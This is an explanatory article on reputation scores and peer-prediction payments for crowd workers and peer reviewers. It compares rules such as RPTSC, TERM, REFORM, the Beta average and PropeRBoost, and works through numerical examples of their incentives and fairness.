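# Reputation scores for truthful reporting in crowdsourcing and peer review

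## Why score reporters over time when their answers cannot be checked?

A reputation score for truthful reporting is a number that an online platform or review system keeps for each person who gives it judgments, based on how well that person's past answers agreed with other people's. These scores matter most in crowdsourcing, where an organization splits a large job into small tasks and offers them to many people over the internet. The tasks might be sorting photographs into acceptable and objectionable, or grading fellow students' essays in an online course. Peer review of scientific papers is similar. In each case, no one has the correct answers to check the judgments against; a firm that already knew which photographs were objectionable, for example, would not need to pay people to sort them.

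A reporter is a person or program that answers tasks and gets a score for it. A peer is another reporter on the same task. Peer prediction means basing the payment for a report on how it compares with peers' reports, without a known correct answer. A round score is what a reporter earns in one round of work, and a standing is the number that the platform computes from past round scores and carries into the next round. Most of the theory comes from economists and computer scientists. They assume that reporters like money and dislike effort, and they look for payments that make honest work the reporters' best choice.

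### What the platform cannot see

*REFORM* (Kanaparthy, Damle and Gujar, 2021), a proposal for paying crowd workers, describes a typical version of the game. In every round, the platform posts a batch of similar tasks and gives each task to at least two reporters. Each reporter then decides whether to work. Working takes time and gives the reporter a private observation ("this photograph looks objectionable to me"), while skipping the work takes almost no effort and gives no observation. The reporter submits an answer, which may differ from what they saw. The platform, which sees only the answers, pays the reporters and starts the next round.

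Platforms can include some tasks whose answers they already know. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) argue in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* that using enough of these tasks to be a real deterrent wastes a lot of work. Some questions cannot have an answer key, such as those about personal preferences or the far future, which Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) mention in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*.

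A platform can use reputation scores to learn about reporters' ability and effort. Some reporters have a better eye or know the subject, but a platform that hires strangers can't tell which ones. Economists call this problem adverse selection. The platform also can't tell whether an able reporter is clicking through the batch without looking, a problem economists call moral hazard. Slivkins and Vaughan (2013), in *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets*, note that a designer may aim a reputation system at either problem or both.

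A reputation score serves the two aims in different ways. When ability is unknown, the score is an estimate that helps the platform find good reporters. When effort is hidden, it is a threat, because slacking today lowers tomorrow's income. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009), writing about ratings of products and sellers, call these the signaling and sanctioning roles of reputation. The two roles can conflict. A platform that wants good estimates should sometimes give work to low-rated reporters, as Slivkins and Vaughan suggest, since otherwise it never learns that a rating was wrong. But doing so can weaken the threat, which is credible only if a low rating has bad consequences for the reporter.

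Screening reporters in advance tests their ability, but doesn't ensure that they will keep making an effort. Students may grade carefully on the screening assignment that earns them the right to grade, then stop trying on the homework that follows, a point Dasgupta and Ghosh credit to David Evans of the online-course company Udacity. Algorithms can identify noisy reporters from their track records and correct for them, but Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, point out that these algorithms need the same people to return and need their answers to carry information, which they don't if everyone guesses. Payments therefore have to give people a reason to work before their track records can be informative.

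### Why plain agreement fails

The simplest rule, called output agreement, pays a fixed sum when a reporter's answer matches that of a randomly chosen peer, and nothing otherwise. The ESP game, a web game from 2004, applied this principle by showing two strangers the same picture and giving them points when they typed the same word.

Output agreement can punish an honest minority view. *Game-theoretic Mechanisms for Eliciting Accurate Information* (Faltings, 2023) describes a traveler who flies with an airline that has an excellent reputation, arrives eight hours late and loses their baggage. Most other passengers had a good flight, so the traveler does better by praising the airline and not mentioning the baggage.

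Worse, reporters can match every time without looking at the task. In Faltings's other example, they all label every picture "horse". This is an equilibrium because no single reporter gains by saying anything else while the others say "horse". The ESP game used a list of forbidden words to prevent this, but the list does not help when a forbidden word is the right one.

More sophisticated payments have the same problem if they depend on only one task and one peer. Jurca and Faltings work through the case of Alice, who rates her plumber. Before the job, she thinks good service is 75% likely. If the work turns out well, she expects the next customer to get good service with probability 0.87, and if it turns out badly, 0.39. She is paid only if her rating matches another customer's, $1.54 for "good" and $2.62 for "bad". If the other customer is honest, Alice expects $1.34 from an honest rating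 after good work and $1.60 after bad work, or about $1.40 on average, and lying would cost her a dollar in either case. But if the customers agree to call every plumber bad, each of them collects $2.62 every time.

It is less clear whether real people find this trick. *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum* (Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca, 2016) cites a 2013 experiment by Gao, Mao and Chen in which players did settle on identical answers. It also describes a test by Huang and Fu in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 words, and a bonus for matching one random peer raised accuracy more than a comparison with known answers did. Workers who stay on the same platform for months probably have much more chance to discover a shared trick than strangers who count nouns for a few minutes.

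Reputation scores make the fault worse. If the platform scores reporters only on how often they agree with each other, and everyone always answers "horse", everyone gets a perfect score.

### The RPTSC payment

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for tasks with two possible answers pays a reporter for matching a peer on the same task, then subtracts the amount of agreement expected from the two reporters' answers on other tasks. People who always say "horse" agree on different pictures just as often as on the same picture, so the subtraction cancels their reward.

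Radanovic and colleagues extended the idea to any number of answers with a payment that they call the Robust Peer Truth Serum for Crowdsourcing, or RPTSC. The platform draws one report from each of the n tasks in the batch, leaving out the reporter's own, and computes f, the share of these reports that give the same answer as the reporter. The report it drew from the reporter's own task serves as the peer's. It then pays:

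- α(1/f − 1) if the peer gave the same answer
- −α if the peer gave a different answer

The constant α sets the size of the stakes. If nobody in the sample gave the reporter's answer, the payment is zero. A platform that cannot collect fines can add α to every payment, or charge α as an entry fee and return it with the payment.

In a large batch, f settles close to the answer's frequency on the other tasks. This is its base rate, q. A match on a common answer therefore pays little and a match on a rare answer pays a lot. Write q(y) for the base rate of answer y, and q′(y|x) for the match probability, meaning the chance that a peer reports y when the reporter has seen x. A reporter who saw x and answers y then earns on average

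α · [q′(1/q − 1) − (1 − q′)] = α · (q′(y|x)/q(y) − 1).

In a small batch, the factor 1 − (1 − q(y))^(n−1) also shrinks this average. It is the chance that the answer y appears at least once on the other n − 1 tasks. For an answer with a base rate of 0.2, it is about 0.87 with ten tasks and above 0.99 with thirty, so the rest of this section omits it.

Someone who never looked at the task has no specific information about it, so their match probability is the base rate, the ratio is 1, and their average payment is zero whatever they answer. This includes the random reporter, who makes no effort and draws an answer from the base rates.

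For a reporter who did look, honesty pays best under what Radanovic and colleagues call the self-predicting condition:

q′(x|x)/q(x) > q′(y|x)/q(y) for every other answer y.

Under the self-predicting condition, seeing x must raise the chance that a peer says x by a larger factor than it raises the chance of any other answer. The reporter need not expect to be in the majority, which output agreement does require. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) call that stronger requirement self-dominating signals. They note that with only two answers, the self-predicting condition reduces to positive correlation between what two reporters see.

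Given this condition, Radanovic and colleagues prove that working and reporting honestly is a strict equilibrium, so that anyone who deviates alone earns less. It is the truthful equilibrium. Their theorem asks for two more things. The average pay for honest work must exceed the extra cost of working over guessing, which the platform can arrange by raising α. The batch must also be large enough to cope with answers that resemble each other, such as temperatures of 25 and 26 degrees. They measure the resemblance with a number Δ between 0 and 1, near 1 when reporters easily confuse neighboring answers, and require

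[1 − (1 − q(x))^(n−1)] / [1 − q(x)^(n−1)] ≥ Δ.

A batch of any size works when there are two possible answers, but size matters when there are more. Under a slightly stricter version of the condition, which also makes honesty the best-paid equilibrium, Δ can be at most 0.19 for a batch of ten tasks whose rarest answer has a base rate of 0.05. With a hundred tasks, it can be as high as 0.96.

Under RPTSC, reporters can still all give the same answer in equilibrium, but they earn nothing, because f is then 1 and 1/1 − 1 is zero. They could also swap labels, all saying "objectionable" for "acceptable" and the reverse, and earn exactly as much as honest reporters, though they would have to coordinate for no gain. A more serious problem arises if the tasks differ in some way that everyone can see without doing the work. Reporters can then agree to answer by that feature, which may earn them more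 than honesty, so the tasks in a batch have to look alike before anyone works on them.

The original work offers little evidence from people. Students on an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university, graded one another's quizzes for bonus points under three schemes: a flat reward, output agreement, and the simpler large-batch form of the truth serum. On the first two quizzes, each student graded four partial solutions, and the schemes showed no significant difference. The researchers raised the load to ten on the third quiz, where students got 6.9% of grades wrong under the truth serum, 10.5% under output agreement and 12.0% under the flat reward. This result fits the theory's prediction, but it is weak evidence because it comes from 46 students and only one of the three quizzes.

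Under RPTSC, honesty is a reporter's best response when the peer is also honest. Some newer payment rules make honesty best whatever the peer does, but they need two reporters to share several tasks. For questions with two answers, Aznag and colleagues prove that no payment rule in a broad class can do this with three shared tasks or fewer, and that with four or five only one formula works, apart from changes of scale. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) gives a method that needs 2n shared tasks for n possible answers, provided that each reporter treats every task the same way. Two people labeling photographs can easily share that many tasks, but two peer reviewers may share only one paper.

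### An honest reporter who loses money

Suppose reporters label photographs A for "acceptable" or B for "objectionable", with base rates of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A reporter who sees A can expect a peer to say A with probability 0.85, but a reporter who sees B can expect a peer to say B with probability only 0.4, perhaps because the offensive detail is easy to miss. A match on A earns α(1/0.8 − 1) = 0.25α, a match on B earns α(1/0.2 − 1) = 4α, and every mismatch loses α.

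| Reporter saw | Reporter says | Chance of a match | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.85 | 0.0625α |
| A | B | 0.15 | −0.25α |
| B | B | 0.40 | α |
| B | A | 0.60 | −0.25α |
| nothing | A | 0.80 | 0 |
| nothing | B | 0.20 | 0 |

The self-predicting condition holds. Seeing B doubles the chance that a peer says B, from 0.2 to 0.4, and cuts the chance of A from 0.8 to 0.6. Honest reporting therefore earns more whether the reporter saw A or B, even though a reporter who saw B thinks a peer is more likely to say A. Under output agreement, that reporter would have said A and matched 60% of the time. Across all photographs, honest work earns an average of 0.8 × 0.0625α + 0.2 × α = 0.25α, so α must be more than four times the reporter's effort of looking, measured in the same units.

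But suppose a reporter sees B and says B. Six times in ten the peer says A, and the reporter loses α. Each of the other four times, the reporter gains 4α, so the average is positive, but an honest reporter who did the work is still penalized more often than not. Kanaparthy and colleagues call this unfair pairing. They blame careless or malicious peers, and worry that reliable reporters will give up and leave. The example has no such peers, though, so honest people who see different things are enough to cause the problem. Bad peers do make it worse. If four peers in ten were random reporters, the chance of a match on B would fall from 0.4 to 0.32, and the reporter would be penalized 68% of the time. Kanaparthy and colleagues' remedy is to compare the reporter with a second peer after a mismatch, if the reporter's reputation is higher than the first peer's. RPTSC guarantees only a good average,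 which is little help to a reporter who needs to clear a threshold. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter standard, stochastic dominance.

The platform also learns very little from a single fine. Over all photographs, the honest reporter in the example loses α on 24% of tasks and the random reporter on 32%. The honest reporter gains 0.25α per task on average, which is small compared with the standard deviation of about 1.2α. Over a hundred independent tasks, the honest reporter's expected total is 25α and the random reporter's is zero, with standard deviations of about 12α and 10α. The platform can usually tell the two apart easily by then, which is the reason to keep score over time.

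A simulation by Radanovic and colleagues partly supports this. They took four weeks of hourly nitrogen dioxide levels at 116 places in Strasbourg, partly measured and partly produced by a physical model, and paid simulated sensors for reporting them. When the sensors moved to random places every hour, the worst-paid honest sensor still averaged more (4.06) than the best-paid sensor that guessed (3.71). When every sensor stayed put, one guesser averaged 26.8, well above most honest sensors, because its guesses happened to fit its own neighborhood better than they fit the city. A long record therefore separates people who do the work from people who guess only if the platform keeps changing which tasks each person gets.

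A platform can use such a record to decide whose answers a reporter's are matched with and who gets a second try. It can also use the record to set pay. *Reputation-based Incentive Protocols in Crowdsourcing Applications* (2011), for example, describes a scheme in which reporters with higher reputations earn more per task and are more likely to get tasks. The platform can also give some reporters' answers more weight when it combines several reports into one verdict, and it can limit a reporter's access or shut them out entirely.

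## How are past round scores turned into one standing?

After ten rounds, a platform has ten scores for each reporter and must combine them into one. A plain average counts a round from last year as much as yesterday's and gives a newcomer with one lucky match a perfect standing. Designers use many formulas to avoid these problems, often with little justification. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, called most other reputation systems "intuitive and ad hoc". Drineas, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Reputation Games and Applications to Proof-of-Reputation Blockchains*, criticize ad hoc formulas in blockchain design, where some systems use reputation to choose which computers may confirm transactions. The paper leaves open how a reputation should change over time.

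### Counting, averaging and multiplying

Jøsang and Ismail's own rule, the Beta average, needs only two counts, the number of good rounds r and the number of bad rounds s:

standing = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The extra terms act like one imaginary good round and one imaginary bad round, so a newcomer starts at 0.5 and one good round raises their score to 0.67 rather than 1. Suppose each round goes well with some fixed probability, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any evidence. The formula gives the expected value of that probability after r good and s bad rounds. For example, seven good rounds and one bad one give 0.8.

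The counts r and s don't have to be whole numbers. A round that went fairly well can add 0.7 to r and 0.3 to s, and a platform can add larger amounts for more valuable jobs. Storing both counts also preserves the amount of evidence, which is lost if the platform stores only the estimate. One good round out of two and 100 out of 200 both give an estimate of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.22 for the first and 0.035 for the second.

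ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the model behind the Beta average is static: it assumes that a person's chance of behaving well never changes. Someone who stops making an effort breaks this assumption. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before adding the newest round, the platform multiplies both old counts by λ:

new r = λ · old r + this round's r, and likewise for s

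With λ = 1, every round keeps its full weight, and with λ = 0, only the latest round matters. The rule uses only the two counts, so the platform does not have to store the history.

The moving average is simpler still. Xiao, Dörfler and van der Schaar (2014), in *Incentive Design in Peer Review*, use it to rate reviewers, such as students who grade one another's assignments:

new standing = (1 − μ) · old standing + μ · newest score

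The step size μ lies between 0 and 1, and a reviewer who did no review in a round keeps the old rating. Xiao and colleagues assume that the platform gets an accurate report of each review's quality, for example because the course later posts the correct answers, so the newest score measures quality rather than agreement. The same formula can also use a score based on a peer's report, but the result is noisier.

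Radanovic and Faltings, in *Learning to Scale Payments in Crowdsourcing with PropeRBoost*, multiply where the other rules add. Each reporter has a reputation ρ, which starts at a small positive number, and after every round

new ρ = old ρ · (1 + η · score)

The constant η, at most ½, sets how much each round counts. Since ρ can grow without limit, the platform converts it into σ = ρ/(ρ + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and uses σ to scale the reporter's pay.

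The score needs some care. The platform estimates the correct answer from other workers' reports, then computes the reporter's performance, which is 1 for agreeing with the estimate and 0 for disagreeing, minus the base rate of the answer given. From this it calculates

score = (1 − k) · performance − k

and chooses k so that a reporter at the lowest acceptable accuracy averages exactly zero. Suppose that two answers are equally common, the estimate is right 90% of the time, and the lowest acceptable accuracy is 70%. Then k is about 0.14, an agreement scores +0.29 and a disagreement scores −0.57. A reporter has to agree with the estimate about two times in three for the average score not to be negative.

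### TERM, line by line

Kanaparthy and colleagues built a reputation score, the Temporal Reputation Model (TERM), for their REFORM framework, which uses it to decide who gets a second pairing. TERM also accounts for speed because they designed it for tasks where early answers are worth more, such as reporting train times or safety incidents.

After a reporter submits answer y, the platform draws a peer's report on the same task at random and computes the round score

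φ = I(match) / (f · t)

where I(match) is 1 if the two reports agree and 0 if they don't, f is the frequency of y in a sample of reports, and t is the time that the reporter took. A match on a rare answer therefore scores more than a match on a common one, as in the RPTSC payment, and a match in half the time scores double.

The platform then rescales all the scores of that round, using the lowest and the highest:

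rescaled φ = (φ − min) / (max − min)

If everyone has the same score, the rescaled score is 0 for all. The next step adds up a reporter's rescaled scores, with a weight λ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the older ones:

ψ = newest score + λ · the one before + λ² · the one before that + …

Kanaparthy and colleagues have the platform keep every past score to compute this sum. It could store only ψ, because the new ψ is λ times the old one plus the newest score. Up to a constant factor, ψ is a moving average that starts from zero, with μ = 1 − λ.

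Finally, the platform passes ψ through a curve:

standing = exp(−exp(−ψ/2))

This is a Gompertz curve, an S-shaped curve with the general form a · exp(b · exp(c · x)), where a is the ceiling, b shifts the curve sideways and c sets how fast it rises. TERM has a = 1, b = −1 and c = −½. *Improving Data Quality with an Accumulated Reputation Model in Participatory Sensing Systems* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2014) traces the curve to the study of population growth.

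Kanaparthy and colleagues took the curve from Kuan Lun Huang, Salil Kanhere and Wen Hu, who used it in 2010 for participatory sensing, in which volunteers measure their surroundings with their phones. *Trust Management and Reputation Systems in Mobile Participatory Sensing Applications*, by Mousa, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, describes how that system collected noise measurements, grouped the reports by location, and rated each report between 0 and 1. The system used the rating to weight the report and to compute the device's reputation with the Gompertz curve. Mousa and colleagues think the curve suits trust because trust also builds up gradually with good behavior.

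In the earlier photograph example, 80% of reports say "acceptable" (A) and 20% say "objectionable" (B). If everyone takes the same time, counted as one unit, TERM gives a score of 1.25 for a match on A, 5 for a match on B and 0 for a miss, which are rescaled to 0.25, 1 and 0. With λ = 0.9, ten matches in a row on A lead to a standing of 0.64 and ten on B to 0.96, although reporters don't control which photographs they get.

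An honest reporter's TERM round score averages 0.25, and a random reporter's averages 0.20. RPTSC deducts for a miss, which brings the random reporter's average payment down to zero, but TERM doesn't, so the random reporter gets 80% of the honest reporter's score without doing any work. The honest reporter's ψ settles around 2.5 and the random reporter's around 2.0, which correspond to standings of about 0.75 and 0.69. Both keep fluctuating by about as much as the difference between them, so the honest reporter has the higher standing only about three-quarters of the time. This example is hard because reporters who see B often disagree. TERM should do better where honest reporters nearly always agree.

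Rewarding speed makes this worse. Before rescaling, an honest reporter who needs time t averages 1.25/t, and a guesser who submits after time u averages 1/u. The guesser gets ahead by answering in less than 80% of the time honest work takes, which is not hard for someone who doesn't look at the photographs. A very fast guesser can also lower everyone else's score. If one of them answers ten times as fast as the others and happens to match on B, the round's maximum rises from 5 to 50, and an ordinary match on B is worth only 0.1 after rescaling.

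Kanaparthy and colleagues prove that TERM rewards early and truthful reports, but the proof compares an honest reporter with one who does the same work, takes at least as long and then lies. For a reporter who guesses, they rely on a separate result about payments, and they say that the standing of random reporters drops significantly. The formulas as printed don't support that claim.

They also argue that reporters gain nothing by all giving the same answer, since f is then 1 and each scores 1/t, the same as they calculate for honest reporting. Equal scores remove the reward for colluding, but they would not be enough to persuade anyone to do the work. After rescaling, the colluders all get 0 if they take equally long. Otherwise the fastest gets 1 and the slowest 0, so their standings depend on speed alone.

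### Ten good rounds, then ten bad ones

The table shows the result of each rule for the same history. For the Beta average and the moving average, a good round counts as 1 and a bad one as 0. For TERM, a good round is the best score of the round and a bad one is a miss. For PropeRBoost, a good round counts as +0.29 and a bad one as −0.57, as calculated above. PropeRBoost has one task per round and uses the settings from a simulation by Radanovic and Faltings, with ρ starting at 0.1 and η = 0.25. The moving average starts at 0.5 with μ = 0.1, and TERM has λ = 0.9.

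| Rule | Start | 3 good | 10 good | then 1 bad | 5 bad | 10 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta average, no forgetting | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Beta average, λ = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Moving average | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| TERM, formula as printed | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| TERM, scores from −1 to 1 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
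| PropeRBoost (σ) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Kanaparthy and colleagues want a standing that builds gradually over several instances of good behavior, falls relatively quickly after bad behavior and levels off near its maximum. TERM as printed does level off, but it rises quickly and falls slowly. Three good rounds raise a reporter's standing from 0.37 to 0.77, while ten bad rounds in a row only lower it from 0.96 to 0.73. One good round lifts a newcomer above 0.5, and a reporter with ten good rounds needs 21 bad ones to fall back below it. Yu and colleagues criticize the Beta average for punishing bad data too mildly, but on this history even the version without forgetting is harsher than TERM.

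Kanaparthy and colleagues say they map the round scores to the interval from −1 to 1, but their formula gives numbers from 0 to 1. A miss therefore never subtracts anything, and a standing falls slowly, only as old successes fade. The error may predate TERM. Yu and colleagues state the same interval for a similar formula, which has an extra factor of 2 and so gives numbers from 0 to 2. Subtracting 1 from their formula would give the right interval, so perhaps the "−1" was dropped at some point.

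In the second TERM row, which uses the announced interval, the standing does collapse. But this is not much of a fix, because on the photographs a match on the common answer A would score −0.5, as if it were a failure, and an honest reporter's standing would sink to almost zero in the long run. Using the RPTSC payment as the round score would probably work better, because its average is positive for honest work and zero for guessing.

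The standing rises fast because of where newcomers start on the curve. A Gompertz curve rises slowly at first, steeply in the middle and slowly again at the end, and with b = −1 it is steepest at ψ = 0. Since ψ never goes below zero in the printed version, every newcomer starts at the steepest point and skips the slow beginning. Setting b = −10 would come much closer to the stated aims, because the standing would start near zero, reach 0.08 after three good rounds and 0.68 after ten, and fall to 0.04 after ten bad ones.

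The shape of the curve matters only when a platform uses the standing's value, for example to set pay. If the platform only checks which of two reporters has the higher standing, as REFORM does, any rising curve gives the same ranking as ψ itself. The choice between the two intervals doesn't change the ranking of reporters who have taken part in the same number of rounds, but it does change where a newcomer ranks among experienced reporters.

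PropeRBoost looks slow in the table because twenty single tasks give it very little evidence. In Radanovic and Faltings's simulation, reporters solve twelve tasks a round for 500 rounds. An honest reporter who is right 85% of the time averages a score of about 0.10, so ρ grows by about 2.5% a round and takes roughly 95 rounds to rise from 0.1 to 1, where σ is one half.

### Choosing the settings

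With λ = 0.9, a round's score loses half its weight in under seven rounds. Whether this is too fast depends on what the standing is for. Ability changes slowly, so a platform that wants to estimate it should give weight to scores from many past rounds. A platform that wants to deter people from slacking off needs a standing that responds quickly to recent scores, which also makes it noisier.

In the photograph example, an honest reporter matches a peer 76% of the time and a guesser 68%. If the platform keeps a moving average of matches with μ = 0.1, each reporter's average has a standard deviation of about 0.10, which is larger than the 0.08 gap between them. With μ = 0.01 the standard deviation falls to about 0.03, and the two become fairly easy to tell apart. But then, 69 rounds after an honest reporter stops working, the average has moved only halfway to its new level. Giving each reporter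 more tasks per round helps because each round score is then an average over several tasks and so less noisy.

To limit the effect of stray results, Yu and colleagues discard a fixed share of the highest and lowest scores in a reporter's history and average the rest. This keeps a few unlucky rounds from hurting an honest reporter, but it also protects one who cheats occasionally.

PropeRBoost and the Beta average without forgetting don't fade old rounds, so the order of the rounds doesn't affect the final number. Ten bad rounds followed by ten good ones give the same result as the history in the table. In PropeRBoost, a long good record can therefore offset many later bad rounds. With the scores used above, a reporter who has built ρ up to 1,000 can disagree with the estimate 45 times in a row before σ falls to one half. σ barely reflects this protection, since it rises only from 0.99 at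 ρ = 100 to 0.999 at ρ = 1,000. TERM limits how much protection a reporter can build up, because ψ can't exceed 1/(1 − λ). With λ = 0.9 the limit is 10 and the highest possible standing is 0.99, while with λ = 0.5 they are 2 and 0.69. A designer who shortens TERM's memory also lowers the highest possible standing, unless they adjust the curve as well.

Many designers want a bad round to lower a reporter's standing more than a good round raises it. The moving average does this for reporters whose standing is already high. At 0.83, a good round adds 0.017 and a bad one subtracts 0.083. At 0.17, a good round adds 0.083 and a bad one subtracts 0.017, so the moving average mostly pulls the standing toward the share of good rounds. In PropeRBoost, the difference depends on the accuracy that the platform demands. Raising the minimum makes each disagreement lower the standing more and each agreement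 raise it less. Required accuracy is a better reason for a penalty than the shape of the moving average's curve. Penalties that escalate with every repeated miss increase the difference further. These penalties also often fall on honest reporters who see what others miss.

The starting value decides how a newcomer compares with someone who has a bad record. Under the Beta average, anyone with more bad rounds than good ones is below the starting value of 0.5 and would do better under a new name. Jøsang and Ismail saw this problem in online trade, where changing one's name erases the feedback. Starting everyone near the bottom removes the incentive to change names, and TERM as printed does so by accident. Its lowest possible standing, 0.37, is also its starting value, so nobody can be worse off than a newcomer. Radanovic and Faltings start ρ low on purpose so that reporters have to prove themselves.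 They also warn that if ρ starts too low, workers can't build up a reputation in a reasonable time and won't respond to the payments.

Finally, the designer must decide whether speed should count. It probably should for a train delay, but doubling a score because a reviewer took half the time on a scientific paper seems a bad idea. Even where speed matters, dividing by t is risky because the score has no upper limit as t goes to zero. Mousa and colleagues describe a safer form, the inverse Gompertz curve, which is 1 minus a Gompertz curve of the delay. It starts near 1 for a prompt answer and falls toward 0 for a late one, so a guesser who answers at once gains little over an honest reporter who answers quickly.

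### Estimating reporters and answers together

All these rules go through the rounds one at a time. A platform can instead use all the reports at once to estimate both the correct answers and how reliable each reporter is. Answers from reliable reporters are probably right, so they help show which other reporters are reliable.

Yu and colleagues use a method of this kind to process measurements before computing reputations. The platform first gives every reporter the same weight and averages the reports. It then reweights the reporters, giving less weight to those whose reports are further from the average, and repeats both steps until the weights hardly change. Suppose four phones measure the same air and report 20, 21, 22 and 60. The plain average is 30.75, which is far from all of them. With a typical value of 0.01 for the constant that keeps the weights finite, the next three averages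 are 22.6, 21.3 and 21.2. The fourth phone's weight falls from 25% to less than half a percent.

If three phones were faulty in the same way and one worked, the same steps would throw out the good one. Yu and colleagues therefore also keep a long-term reputation. When corrupted data outnumber good data in one round, the reporters' earlier records can still shift the result toward the good data.

*Reputation-based Worker Filtering in Crowdsourcing* (2014), by Srikanth Jagabathula, Lakshminarayanan Subramanian and Ashwin Venkataraman, uses reputation scores to filter out workers. For tasks with two possible answers, the method penalizes workers when their labels conflict with other people's, removes the workers with the worst scores, and estimates the answers from the remaining labels. It is designed to handle workers who may follow any strategy, not only those who make random mistakes.

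Such methods use the evidence more fully than a running score. If a reporter turns out to be unreliable, the platform can correct everything that depended on their reports, including the scores of people compared with them. But reporters can't easily work out how an answer will affect their standing, and it can change when they have done nothing, so the standing is a weaker incentive. The estimates are also useless if nearly everyone guesses, as Witkowski and Parkes warned.

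PropeRBoost combines the two approaches. Its running score compares each report with an answer that an algorithm by Karger, Oh and Shah estimates from all the workers' reports. In the simulation, each task gets about six reports from workers whose accuracy ranges from 50% to 100%. A random peer is right 75% of the time on average, and the estimate about 90%. An honest reporter who is right 85% of the time would agree with a random peer on 67.5% of tasks, and a guesser who is right 60% of the time on 55%. They would agree with the estimate on 78% and 58% of tasks. The gap grows from 12.5 to 20 percentage points, so the platform needs far fewer rounds to tell honest reporters from guessers.

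## Can a good standing protect an honest reporter from an unlucky pairing?

PropeRBoost replaces the random peer with an estimate, so scores depend less on luck. In REFORM, Kanaparthy and colleagues keep the random peer but give some reporters another try after a mismatch. They credit Ece Kamar and Eric Horvitz with first pointing out, in 2012, that payments for agreement can penalize honest workers.

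### How REFORM works

The platform chooses a payment rule based on agreement, a reputation score, and a maximum number of pairings, k. Kanaparthy and colleagues use RPTSC and TERM, but other rules and scores would fit too. When a reporter submits an answer, the platform:

1. updates the reporter's standing;
2. draws a random peer who worked on the same task;
3. pays the full reward for a match if the two answers agree;
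4. goes back to step 2 if the answers differ, the reporter's standing is higher than the peer's, and it has drawn fewer than k peers;
5. charges the usual penalty for a mismatch in all other cases.

Kanaparthy's (2023) master's thesis, *Agent Reputation and Reward Fairness in Peer-Based Crowdsourcing Mechanisms*, gives an example with two honest reporters and a malicious one. If an honest reporter is paired with the malicious one and they disagree, RPTSC charges the honest reporter. Under REFORM, the honest reporter's higher standing allows another pairing, which may match them with the other honest reporter and earn them the full reward.

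Drawing another peer helps only if a task has at least three reporters. Kanaparthy and colleagues assume only two, so the platform would just draw the same peer again. Peer review often has this problem, since a paper may have only two or three reviewers.

For urgent tasks, the platform also multiplies the payment by a factor β(t), which shrinks as the reporter takes longer. The factor applies to penalties as well as rewards, so a late mismatch costs the reporter less than an early one.

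Anyone who implements REFORM should follow the description rather than the printed algorithms. One algorithm updates TERM only when it draws a second peer, so a reporter who matches the first peer keeps their old standing. Another stops after a single pairing when k = 2.

### Why not average over several peers?

A simpler remedy is to compare the reporter with several peers and pay the average. Kanaparthy and colleagues consider this and reject it. Suppose a match pays g, a mismatch pays a smaller amount l, and each pairing has an even chance of a match. Averaging gives an expected payment of ½g + ½l, the same as one pairing. With a second pairing, the expected payment is

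(½ + r/4) · g + (½ − r/4) · l

where r is the chance that the reporter's standing is higher than the first peer's. This is larger for any r above zero.

They also object that averaging raises the expected pay of random reporters and therefore the budget, but their own calculation gives the same expected payment for one peer as for several. Radanovic and colleagues point out that for their truth serum, averaging over peers leaves the expected payment unchanged and only reduces its variance. A random reporter still earns zero on average, however many peers the platform uses, whereas REFORM does pay random reporters more.

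How much averaging helps depends on why honest reporters disagree. In the photograph example, a reporter who saw "acceptable" (A) expects a peer to agree with probability 0.85, and one who saw "objectionable" (B) with probability 0.4. These probabilities would arise, for example, if half of the photographs contained an offensive detail that each reporter notices 40% of the time, and the other half contained nothing offensive.

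In this example, a reporter who correctly gives the minority answer, B, loses money 60% of the time when paired with one peer, but only 13% of the time if the platform averages over four. Averaging makes a reporter who gives the common answer, A, lose money more often, 33% of the time instead of 15%, but the losses are smaller and rarely exceed 0.4α.

A platform that wants to reserve this protection for reporters in good standing could average their payments over more peers. That would lower their risk without changing anyone's expected payment, preserving the incentives of plain RPTSC. The platform could also infer payments statistically from all the reports instead of relying on individual peers. In a simulation in *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018), payments inferred this way depended almost only on a worker's own strategy, while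 payments under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule shifted with other workers' strategies.

### Two definitions of fairness

Kanaparthy and colleagues measure how far an honest reporter's average payment falls short of the best payment, the one for a match. They call a rule γ-fair if this shortfall, averaged over what the reporter might see, equals 1/γ. A larger γ is fairer. In a large batch, the shortfall is

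- αΣ(1 − q′) for RPTSC
- αΣ(1 − q′)(1 − rq′) for REFORM with k = 2

where the sums run over the possible answers and q′ is the chance of matching a peer after seeing that answer. In the photograph example, the shortfall is 0.75α under RPTSC and 0.57α under REFORM if r is one half.

This definition depends on the size of the payments, so a platform that halves α doubles its γ without treating anyone more fairly. The short version that Kanaparthy and colleagues published in 2022 fixes this by redefining γ as the shortfall divided by the best payment, so a smaller γ is now fairer. By this measure, the example improves from 0.75 to about 0.47.

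Both versions count every mismatch as unfair, even in the photograph example, where everyone is honest. The measure also ignores what happens to random reporters, so a rule that penalized no one would look fairer.

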